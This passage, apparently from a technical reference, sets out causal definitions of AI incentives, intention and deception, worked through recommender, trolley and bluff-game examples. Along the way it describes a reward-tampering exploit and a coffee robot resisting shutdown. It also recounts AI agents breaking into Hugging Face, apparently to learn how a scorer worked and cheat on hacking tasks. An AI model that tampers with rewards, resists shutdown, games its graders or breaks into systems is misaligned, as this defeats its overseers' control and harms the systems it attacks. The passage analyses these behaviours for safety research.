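To prove completeness, we need a model with value of control for every diagram that has such a path. If the path avoids the decision, we can set $X$ to 0 and let each later variable on the path copy the one before it. Utility is then 0, but an agent that could set $X$ to 1 would get a utility of 1. If the path goes through the decision, the proof uses a model in which $X$ normally blocks a signal that the agent needs, so the agent could let the signal through if it controlled $X$.

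A variable can have value of information without having value of control. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of physical activity, so the calorie program might benefit from observing them. But dirtying the clothes in some other way wouldn't make anyone fitter, so the program gains nothing by controlling them.

### The opponent's resignation

Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot cause it. For example, suppose the program has an even chance of beating an opponent that never resigns, and gets a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Control over resignation would raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 1. But this incentive doesn't help predict which moves the program will play, because no move affects whether the opponent resigns.

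The 2019 preprint had partly anticipated this. Everitt and colleagues wrote that we may wish gravity were weaker but can do little about it. They interpreted an intervention incentive as a possible goal of the agent only if the variable was downstream of a decision.

However, they also argued that variables the agent apparently can't influence can still matter, because the diagram may be wrong. For example, the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to give itself a high reward without finishing the game. A designer who didn't know about the flaw would draw no arrow from the agent's moves to the reward mechanism. The reward mechanism would still have value of control, so the designer would know to protect it. Value of control is therefore useful for deciding what to protect, although it is a poor predictor of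 what an agent will do.

### Influence through a variable

Carey and colleagues wanted a definition that also required the agent to be able to influence the variable. The result was the instrumental control incentive, in which control of the variable is a means to utility. A variable $X$ has one if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are some information $i$ that the agent might receive and some alternative decision $d$ such that

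$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid i\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid i\,].$$

The left side is a nested counterfactual. The agent makes its usual decision, but $X$ takes the value that it would have had under $d$. (The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues doesn't specify which $d$ it means, so this is the 2020 version.)

With the neutral post as the alternative, the two sides are the 2 and 4 clicks calculated earlier. They differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion.

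Everitt and colleagues explain the definition informally by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through $X$, and the second has all the remaining effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if the first copy affects utility. For the recommender, the first copy determines how the post affects the user's opinion, and the second determines which post appears on the screen. Switching the first copy to "neutral" while keeping the political post on the screen loses 2 clicks.

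Giving the agent full control of $X$ would not work, as they point out, because it would turn the definition back into value of control. Suppose that users stay calm whichever post they see. The neutral post is then best, with 3 clicks, and control of the user's opinion would raise this to 5. But changing the copy of the decision that affects the opinion makes no difference, because both posts leave the user calm. The recommender is in the same position as the chess program whose opponent never resigns.

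Researchers make the same comparison in causal mediation analysis to separate the routes by which a cause has its effect. They might measure, for example, how much of an exercise programme's effect on blood pressure comes from weight loss. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the intermediate variable takes the value it would have under a different treatment, while the treatment otherwise stays the same. In the recommender example, the natural indirect effect of switching to the neutral post, through the opinion, is $2 - 4 = -2$ clicks. An instrumental control incentive exists when, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision has a nonzero average natural indirect effect.

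The graphical criterion is that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If no directed path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ always equals $X$. If no directed path leads from $X$ to utility, changing $X$ has no effect on utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so the criterion is sound. The minimal reduction is unnecessary here because a path that starts at the decision can't return to it and so never uses an information link.

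To prove completeness, take any diagram with such a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and let each later variable on the path copy the one before it. The only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets utility 1. If $X$ instead had the value it would take when the decision is 0, the variables after it would copy that value and utility would be 0.

The lecturer's decision whether to put a lecture online affects attendance, and attendance affects exam results, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on both. The lecturer would also like fewer students to be ill, but putting the lecture online doesn't affect illness, so illness has value of control but no instrumental control incentive.

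The 2021 paper describes the new concept as a refinement of value of control. This is accurate for diagrams, where every variable that passes the new test also passes the old one. But in a particular model, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive and no value of control. Suppose both posts have an appeal of 3. The political post then gets 5 clicks, the most that any combination of post and opinion can give, so further control of the opinion would add nothing. It would get only 3 if the user stayed calm, however, so the recommender still benefits from the post's effect on the user's opinion.

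### Side effects

A system can also affect people in ways that don't help it meet its objective. Suppose a second recommender has a political post with a catchy headline and an appeal of 4. The post still agitates users, but agitation adds no clicks. Like the original recommender, this one gets 4 clicks from the political post and 3 from the neutral post, so it shows the political post and leaves users agitated. The two recommenders' logs would be identical. But the second would still get 4 clicks if the user stayed calm, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

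An experimenter could not distinguish the two recommenders even with data from every possible policy. They would have to change the opinion separately, for example by calming users who have seen the political post. Clicks would then fall to 2 for the original recommender and stay at 4 for the second. Carey makes the same point with a smaller pair of models. In both, the decision $D$ is 0 or 1 and another variable $W$ copies it. Utility is $W + D$ in the first model and $2D$ in the second. The two utilities are equal unless someone intervenes on $W$, but only the first model has an instrumental control incentive on $W$.

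People may care about the agitation whether or not it earns clicks. Carey therefore added the impact incentive in his 2024 thesis, and it also appears in a June 2025 revision of the 2020 paper, retitled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. The definition compares optimal policies with a baseline policy $\pi'$ that the modeller chooses, such as always showing the neutral post. The modeller also chooses a distance function $\delta$ and a threshold $c > 0$. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

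$$\mathbb{E}[\,\delta(X^{\pi}(\varepsilon), X^{\pi'}(\varepsilon))\,] > c,$$

where $X^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ is the value of $X$ under policy $\pi$ when the noise terms are $\varepsilon$. (The thesis limits the definition to variables that the decision doesn't influence. This must be a slip, because its own theorem about impact incentives requires the opposite.)

Adding two variables to the original recommender shows how this differs from the earlier concepts. Agitated users sleep badly, but their sleep has no effect on clicks. Public holidays add 1 click whichever post the user sees, and today is not a holiday. The recommender still gets 4 clicks from the political post. The baseline is the neutral post, and the distance is 1 if a variable changes and 0 if it doesn't.

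| Variable | Most clicks if the recommender controlled it | Clicks if it were as under the neutral post | Distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Opinion | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Sleep | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A variable has value of control if its number in the second column differs from 4, and it has an instrumental control incentive if its number in the third column does. With a threshold of 0.5, a variable with a distance of 1 has an impact incentive. The holiday therefore has only value of control, sleep has only an impact incentive, and the opinion has all three.

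The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is that $X$ and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, though not necessarily on the same path. If $X$ is not downstream of the decision, every policy leaves it the same. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact relative to itself. To prove the criterion complete, Carey uses a model in which $X$ and the utility both copy a decision of 0 or 1. An optimal policy must choose 1, so it has an impact relative to a baseline of always choosing 0.

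Most variables downstream of a decision pass the test for an impact incentive, including every variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive and many that fail it. Whether there is an impact incentive also depends on the baseline, which is what the modeller decides to count as the normal course of events. If showing the political post were the baseline, the recommender would have no impact incentive on either opinion or sleep, although users would be just as agitated and sleep just as badly.

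An analyst without the concept of impact incentives could be falsely reassured by the table. There is no instrumental control incentive on sleep, but the recommender gains by agitating people, and agitated people sleep badly. In a related warning, Carey and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it, since an incentive on the proxy may lead to the same decisions.

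### When the modeller moves the decision

Whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect can depend on which part of a system the modeller treats as the agent. Carey gives the example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, of a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose its action affects the next state of the world, which in turn affects its reward. If we treat the whole program as the agent, a path runs from the action through the next state to the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state.

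We could instead treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, and no arrow runs to it from the next state. The agent's effect on the next state now counts as a side effect, although the program and its behaviour are the same. As Carey notes, the agent's influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to earn reward.

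Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with actor-critic systems, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's objective is a high score from the critic, and the critic's objective is to predict reward accurately. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world to get reward, but under the single-agent definition it has no instrumental control incentive on the state. The definition does not account for how the critic's scores adapt to the rewards that the actor's actions bring.

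When a single agent makes several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with two dials that opens only when both are set to 9. The agent sets one dial, then the other, and gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens. If it has set the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second, because any setting other than 9 would reduce its utility from 1 to 0. If it has set the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut whatever it does next, so it has no such incentive.

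Carey therefore distinguishes between incentives that are present under all policies, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy. The incentive on the second dial is present under all optimal policies, but not under all policies. The single-decision tests can still rule out all four. To apply them, we treat the other decisions as chance nodes, which works because a policy is just another function. If a test rules out an incentive in the resulting diagram, no policy at the other decisions can create it.

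### Direction and strength

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions whether or not it will agitate users. The definition requires only that two expected utilities differ, and either can be the larger. It is also satisfied if a decision the agent doesn't make would have changed utility through the opinion. The following recommenders all have the same diagram, and the neutral post always has an appeal of 3.

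| Appeal of political post | Clicks added by agitation | Best post | Clicks from best post | Clicks if the opinion were as under the other post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | political | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | neutral | 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | −1 | political | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | neutral | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns differ in every row, so all four recommenders have an instrumental control incentive on the opinion. But only the recommender in the top row agitates users and gains by it. With a bonus of 0.5 clicks, agitation would not make up for the less appealing post, so the recommender leaves users calm. When agitation reduces clicks by 1, the recommender agitates users anyway, because the political post is appealing enough to make up for the loss. When agitation reduces clicks by 2, the recommender gains by keeping users calm.

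"Wants to control the user's opinion" reasonably describes the top row and perhaps the bottom one, but it is misleading for the recommender that would get more clicks if its post didn't agitate anyone. Carey's thesis introduces instrumental control incentives as cases where the agent can influence a variable and "thereby increase the expected utility", but the formula also covers influence that lowers expected utility. We need a definition of intention to say that agitation is one of the agent's reasons for choosing a post.

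The direction also matters when designers try to limit side effects. One proposal subtracts a penalty from the agent's utility when the agent moves a variable away from a baseline. Suppose the original recommender loses 3 points when the user is agitated. The political post is now worth $4 - 3 = 1$, so the recommender shows the neutral post, which is worth 3. If the user were agitated anyway, the neutral post would be worth $5 - 3 = 2$. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion, but it now gains by keeping the user calm. Carey points out that such penalties give the agent a reason to control the variable they protect. If something else were about to agitate the user, an agent with a wider choice of actions might intervene to prevent it.

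The definition also doesn't measure how strong the incentive is. A recommender satisfies it whether agitation brings one extra click per million users or 2 per user. The size of the natural indirect effect is a better candidate for measuring strength than value of control, which can be zero when the agent already has all the control it could use. The effect of agitation is four times as large in the top row of the table as in the row below it, where the two click counts differ by only 0.5.

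The natural indirect effect can be hard to measure, however, because it depends on how users would respond to the political post if they had the opinions the neutral post would have given them. Nobody can observe the same user forming an opinion under both posts in otherwise identical circumstances. Carey concludes that measuring the strength of these incentives from realistic data will require either assumptions about independence or new definitions that are easier to test.

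In the earlier variation, where one user in four is agitated whatever appears on the screen, the political post would get 2.5 clicks on average if users' opinions were as they are under the neutral post. An experimenter could calculate this by measuring how many users are agitated after the neutral post and, separately, how much agitation adds to clicks on the political post. The calculation is valid if the noise terms are independent, as is assumed in a structural causal model. But if the users who are always agitated also respond to agitation with more clicks than others do, the true figure is higher than 2.5.

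## What an agent intends

Philosophers often explain intention with an example about two bombers. The terror bomber attacks a town to kill civilians, because their deaths will demoralise the enemy and shorten the war. The strategic bomber attacks a weapons factory to shorten the war, knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians nearby. Both foresee and cause the deaths, but only the terror bomber intends them, because they are his means of shortening the war, while for the strategic bomber they are a side effect.

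We can tell the bombers apart by asking what each would do if the civilians were going to die of a disease that night anyway. The terror bomber could stay at home, but the strategic bomber would still fly because the factory would still be standing. Three formal accounts of intention build on questions like this, and the latest uses the same models as the definitions of incentives.

### Intention in trolley problems

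In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) tried to explain how people infer what someone else intended. They represent the person's situation as an influence diagram and assume an optimal policy. They then find the best foreseen outcome, which is the assignment of values to all nodes that maximizes the product of utility and probability. They define an intention as a smallest set of nodes, with their foreseen values, whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy.

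In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch, diverting the trolley to a side track where it will kill one man. All else equal, she would slightly prefer not to throw the switch. If we remove the five people from the diagram, she has no reason to throw it, so she intends to save them. If we remove the man, she still throws it, so his death is a side effect.

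In another version, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley will reach the five people unless it hits the man. Removing the collision now changes the optimal policy, so she intends the trolley to hit him. She still doesn't intend to kill him, because the trolley would stop even if he survived.

The researchers also gave 100 people 11 versions of the standard problem, which varied the number of strangers on the tracks or put the bystander's brother there. Participants judged whether the bystander threw the switch in order to kill those on the side track, and whether throwing it was permissible. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with these judgments, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five had a correlation of 0.95. But none of the 11 versions had a loop, so the experiment mostly tested how people infer someone's desires, such as whether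 he wants his brother dead. For the loop, the researchers relied on an earlier finding that people think throwing the switch is less permissible in that case.

### Choosing the alternatives

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) moved the idea into structural causal models. Its definition holds variables at the values they would have had after the agent's actual choice, instead of removing nodes. Roughly, the agent intended to affect a variable if some alternative action would have been at least as good with that variable fixed in this way.

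An agent can have several reasons for an action, which complicates the definition. In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and gains 50 units of utility from each death. If either victim were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Testing one death at a time would therefore show, absurdly, that he intended neither. The definition solves this by allowing a larger set of variables to be held fixed together. The set must be minimal, because otherwise any side effect added to it would count as intended.

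Which outcomes an agent seems to intend can also depend on which alternatives we consider. Daniel, a philanthropist, values schools and clinics equally and can fund one of two programmes, each with an overhead of 1. The first supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a net value of 8, and the second supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a net value of 6. He picks the first, and he seems to intend to support both schools and clinics. But if the 5 schools were guaranteed funding, the second programme would be worth $5 + 5 - 1 = 9$, so he would switch. Guaranteeing the 4 clinics wouldn't make him switch, so it looks as if he intends only to support schools. The problem disappears if we compare his choice only with doing nothing, because he would then stop giving only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed.

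Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeller choose a reference set of alternatives. Suppose a man has two equally well-paid job offers, and takes the one that will impress his girlfriend rather than the one that would please his parents. If the reference set contains only unemployment, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it contains only the other job, he intends just to impress her. People do give reasons this way, but two modellers who choose different reference sets can disagree about what an agent intends while agreeing about everything it would do.

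The definition so far tells us which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which outcomes it intends. A surgeon who performs a risky cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends an outcome if it intends to affect the variable and the outcome is the best of those it considers possible. They admit that "hopes" is sometimes the better word, since nobody would say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot.

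### Holding outcomes fixed only where they matter

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a video recommender to show a problem with defining intention by the best outcome. The recommender does best when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about. Under the 2018 definition, it intends the viewing time it gets from sleeping users but not the viewing time it gets by choosing videos.

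Ward and colleagues fix this by attaching intentions to outcomes in particular settings of the noise terms. An agent with policy $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables $O$ in a setting $\varepsilon$ if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a set of variables $Y$ that includes $O$, and each variable in $Y$ has its own set of noise settings. For every variable in $O$, these settings include $\varepsilon$.
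2. The reference set contains a policy $\hat\pi$ such that
$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}\,] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}_{Y_{\pi|W}}\,].$$
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

The left side of the inequality is the expected utility of the agent's own policy, $\pi$. The right side is the expected utility if the agent followed the reference policy instead, but each variable in $Y$ still took the value it would have had under $\pi$ in the settings chosen for that variable. $W$ stands for all of these sets of settings. If the reference policy is then at least as good, the agent has no remaining reason to prefer $\pi$.

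The larger set $Y$ in the first condition allows an agent to have several reasons for an action. In one of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough on its own. All three belong to $Y$, so she intends them all. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. The third condition excludes the newsletter from what she intends, because she would stop giving if the three benefits were guaranteed, whether or not she got the newsletter.

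To see how the settings work, suppose half of the video recommender's users like only comedy and the other half only drama, but anyone will watch addictive videos. The recommender gets a utility of 1 when the user watches. Showing everyone addictive videos gives an average utility of 1, and showing everyone comedy gives 0.5. Guaranteeing that drama fans watch would be enough to raise the comedy policy's average to 1, because comedy fans would watch anyway. So relative to the comedy policy, the recommender intends drama fans to watch. It also intends comedy fans to watch if the reference set also includes showing everyone drama.

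A recommender that showed each user what they liked would also earn 1. Relative to this policy, the addictive one has no intended outcomes, because the inequality holds before we guarantee anything. This is reasonable, since the recommender gains nothing by choosing addictive videos over good ones. But the result depends heavily on the reference set, and someone who asks why the recommender shows addictive videos probably has the good videos in mind as the alternative.

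### No intention without influence

An agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where the outcome is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Guaranteeing the outcome there would make no difference, so the third condition removes that setting from the set. This is why the recommender doesn't intend users to fall asleep.

Ward and colleagues also prove that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. "Actual cause" is Halpern's term for a cause in a particular case, as opposed to a general tendency. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have broken it with his own rock if she hadn't thrown hers. Her throw still counts as an actual cause, because the bottle would have survived if she hadn't thrown and Billy had stayed still, as he in fact did. The proof shows that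 an intended outcome would have been different under the reference policy, so it doesn't need this refinement.

The theorem concerns the agent's own model because people can be wrong about what they are doing. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. The plan makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death. But in Louis's model, hitting the pedestrian has no effect on his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle that way.

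The result is less convincing when an agent knows that someone else will cause the outcome if the agent doesn't. Suppose a hired killer is certain that a second killer will shoot the victim if he doesn't. The death is then the same under all his policies, so by this definition he can't intend it, even if he deliberately shoots the victim, though he may intend to be the one who gets paid. Many people would say he intends the death too.

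The definition also covers only what lawyers call direct intent, which requires that the agent desired the outcome, at least as a means. Ward and colleagues try to meet Hal Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent in algorithms, but Ashton wants a legal definition to cover indirect intent too. In his example, someone blows up a plane in flight to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths don't help the bomber get the money, so Ashton would count them as indirectly rather than directly intended. Someone who wants to hold AI systems responsible for harms they foresee but don't desire would therefore need a second definition.

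### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps it achieve another goal. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and other writers on AI safety have argued that very different final goals could lead to the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot designed only to fetch coffee. To succeed, it must get beans, operate the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If any of these steps were going to happen anyway, the robot could do just as well with a policy that skipped that step, so it intends all of them.

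Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive is also sound and complete for intention. The criterion is that a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to utility. A designer who removes every such path through the off switch therefore rules out both the incentive and the intention.

The minimality condition can give odd results when an agent values the means as well as the end. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, studying lowers a student's utility by 1, good grades raise it by 10, and the job she will get with those grades raises it by another 10, so she gets 19 if she studies. If she were guaranteed good grades, she would also get the job, so she would skip studying and get 20. If she were guaranteed only the job, she would still study, because she would get only 10 otherwise. The smallest set of outcomes that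 would lead her not to study if guaranteed therefore contains only the grades. By this definition, she doesn't intend to get the job, even though she would have studied for the job alone.

Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her changes the answer. Guaranteeing her that feeling and the job would be just enough to stop her studying, so she now intends both. Similarly, in the loop version of the trolley problem, the bystander intends the man's death if the modeller uses a single variable for hitting him and killing him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intention depends on the choice of variables, and Ward and colleagues' definition inherits this weakness.

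### The recommender's reasons

The engineers disagreed about whether their recommender wanted to agitate people. The recommender shows the political post, which gets 4 clicks, and the reference policy is to show the neutral post, which gets 3. If users were going to be agitated anyway, the neutral post would get $3 + 2 = 5$ clicks, which is at least as good as 4, so the recommender intends the agitation.

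If the appeal of the political post rises from 2 to 5, the post gets $5 + 2 = 7$ clicks. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, because it would get only 5 clicks if the opinion were as it is under the neutral post. But it doesn't intend to agitate the user, because even if the user were agitated whichever post it showed, the neutral post would get only 5 clicks and the recommender would still show the political one. The table adds the case from the last section in which agitation reduces the number of clicks by one. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion in all three cases.

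| Appeal of political post | Clicks added by agitation | Clicks from political post | Clicks from neutral post if the user were agitated anyway | Does the recommender intend the agitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 | no |
| 5 | −1 | 4 | 2 | no |

The bottom row shows the clearest improvement over the earlier definition. The agitation there reduces the post's clicks, so nobody would call it a reason for showing the post.

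The answer in the middle row is less secure because it depends on how we draw the model. The direct arrow from the post to the clicks represents the post's appeal, which has no node that we could hold fixed. If we add one, the neutral post gets 7 clicks when we hold the appeal at 5 and keep the user agitated, but only 5 clicks when we do just one of these. The smallest set that makes the neutral post as good now contains both, so the recommender intends the agitation after all, just as Louis intends both deaths. In the bottom row, holding the appeal at 5 is enough alone, so the answer stays the same.

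The right answer for the middle row is unclear. The recommender would show the political post even if nobody became agitated, which suggests that the agitation is only a side benefit. But if the two posts were equally appealing, it would choose the political one solely because of the agitation.

Intention is the stricter notion in these examples, but an agent can also intend something without having an instrumental control incentive on it. Suppose an agent sends a warning by both email and text message, and gets a utility of 1 if either arrives. If the email were going to arrive anyway, sending nothing would be just as good, so the agent intends the email to arrive. But if we stopped only the email, the text would still arrive and utility would stay at 1, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the email. By the same reasoning, there is none on the text.

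### Testing systems for intentions

Applying the definition to a real system requires knowing its goals and its model of the world, and we usually know neither. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. They treat a system as a function from interventions to policies, which describes how it would behave if it knew that we had changed its environment. The test for a response incentive instead keeps the policy fixed. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change its policy. As before, the sets of variables and settings must be minimal.

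The two versions provably agree if the system finds an optimal policy after every intervention and departs from the reference policy only when it gains by doing so.

Ward and colleagues first apply their definition of intention to published experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which a player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change the agent's policy, so it didn't intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course to collect the coin, so they did intend to get it. Strictly, the experiment shows only that the coin by itself wasn't a sufficient reason for the first agent. Ward and colleagues say checking every larger set of outcomes would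 be infeasible.

Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to a prompt and seeing whether the meaning of the reply changed. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, the model recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model had intended to get him to seek help.

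In another demonstration, they told the model to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and carried on when the user mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the user towards "monkey" and then moved on, as expected if getting the user to say "monkey" was an instrumental goal.

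The paper demonstrates the test in eight short exchanges but gives no success rates, so we can't tell how often rewording a prompt would have changed the reply by chance. The test also went wrong in one exchange, where the model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that the model had intended to teach him to make C-4.

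Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or the new sentence may have shifted the balance between its goals of being helpful and being harmless, in which case the intention may have been real. In both explanations, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A useful control would be a user who says that he does *not* know how to make C-4. If the model also refused him, the refusal would be due to the mention of the explosive, not the guarantee. The apple serves as such a control in the banana test.

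### Whether this is really intention

A critic could object that changing one's behaviour when an outcome is guaranteed isn't what people ordinarily mean by intention. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold and leaves it off if something else keeps the room warm. By the behavioural definition, it intends to warm the room, though it has no plans and doesn't weigh reasons. Ward and colleagues quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's warning against describing language models with words such as "believes" and "intends".

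They reply that a definition with a behavioural test avoids this problem, because it gives the word a precise meaning that doesn't depend on the system's internals. They also limit their claim to the intention *with which* an agent acts, and set aside intentions for the future and intentional mental states. They accept that the definition applies to a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as maximising utility.

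This reply is good enough for predicting behaviour. It is useful to know that the coffee robot stops resisting once its coffee is safe, whatever we call that. But the reply doesn't justify conclusions that rest on the ordinary meaning of intention, such as that a system deserves blame. And the theorem linking behaviour to the agent's own reasons applies only to systems that respond optimally to every intervention. The evidence that GPT-4 comes close is indirect, namely that it adapts to its prompts and can do many kinds of task. Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far language models meet this assumption.

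### A motive for an attack

The following application of the test is this reference's own. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and helped to investigate, concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the tasks, rather than by stealing answers. The investigators relied heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. A summary by one of the investigators, under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), lists other reasons the agents gave, including finding solutions to specific tasks and obtaining credentials.

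To confirm this motive using Ward and colleagues' test, we would need to know what the agents would have done if they were going to learn how the scorer worked anyway. An experimenter could put copies of the agents in a simulation of the situation, give them the scorer's code and see whether they still attacked. The reference policy would be to carry on without attacking. If the agents stopped attacking, learning about the scorer was a sufficient reason for the attack. If they still attacked, it might have been one reason among several, so the experimenter would have to supply solutions and credentials as well, separately and together. Other copies should receive irrelevant code, in case any new material changes what they do.

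The code that the experimenter supplies should also check how the agents obtained their answers, because the agents believed that the scorer did this. OpenAI had not included such a check, so an agent that saw the real code would learn that it could already cheat successfully, and might call off the attack for that reason alone.

About 700 agents joined the attack, possibly for different reasons, so the experimenter would need to test many of them. METR's investigators could not have run such tests on the main model involved, because they had no way to query it.

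## Belief, deception and honesty

People often mislead one another by accident, so philosophers usually make intention part of the definition of deception. On a standard definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. The causal definition of intention covers part of this, but the rest requires a definition of belief and a model with at least two agents. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) provides both. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates its definitions and applies them to a game in which one side bluffs.

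### A game with a bluff

A structural causal game is like a structural causal influence model, but with several agents. Each agent has its own decision and utility nodes and chooses a policy for its decisions. The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies where no agent could gain by changing only its own.

In the game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which it is, but its rival doesn't. The defender defends or retreats, and the rival sees this before deciding whether to attack. The rival gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 if the rival leaves it alone. It also gets 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

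In one Nash equilibrium, the defender always defends, and the rival attacks only if the defender retreats. The table shows what each side gets if the rival follows this policy.

| Defender's type | Defender's action | Rival's response | Defender's utility | Rival's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | defend | leave alone | 3 | 1 |
| strong | retreat | attack | 0 | 0 |
| weak | defend | leave alone | 2 | 0 |
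| weak | retreat | attack | 1 | 1 |

A weak defender gets 2 by bluffing and only 1 by retreating, so it bluffs. The rival can't tell a bluff from real strength, but 90% of defenders are strong, so it does best by not attacking when the defender defends. It gets 0.9 on average this way, compared with 0.1 if it attacked.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The definition of belief refers only to what an agent does and would do. Let $\phi$ be a proposition about the variables, such as "the defender is strong". Write $D_\phi$ for the decision the agent would make if it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and $D_{\neg\phi}$ for its decision if it had observed that $\phi$ is false. The agent believes $\phi$ in a setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise terms if

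$$D(\varepsilon) = D_\phi(\varepsilon) \quad \text{and} \quad D(\varepsilon) \neq D_{\neg\phi}(\varepsilon).$$

When the defender bluffs, the rival does not attack, just as it would not if it had observed that the defender was strong. If the rival had observed that the defender was weak, it would have attacked. The rival therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong.

Under the definition, no agent can believe both a proposition and its negation, since its decision would have to both equal and differ from $D_{\neg\phi}$. An agent also can't have a false belief about something it observes, because if it has observed that $\phi$ is false, its decision is already $D_{\neg\phi}$. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) describe this kind of belief as "acceptance", meaning that the agent acts as though it were certain of the proposition,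 whatever is going on inside it.

Acceptance can be very different from belief in the ordinary sense. Suppose a homeowner buys fire insurance even though she thinks a fire is unlikely. She would also have bought it if she had known that her house would burn down, but not if she had known that it wouldn't. By the definition, she believes that her house will burn down. We can avoid this result by also modelling her decision about whether to move her furniture out. She would move it if she knew that a fire was coming, and she hasn't done so. An agent's beliefs under this definition can therefore depend on which decisions the modeller includes.

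### The conditions for deception

As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, the definition sets three conditions for one agent, $S$, to deceive another, $T$, about $\phi$:

1. the decision that $T$ makes is one that $S$ intended to bring about;
2. $\phi$ is false, but $T$ believes it;
3. $S$ doesn't believe $\phi$ itself.

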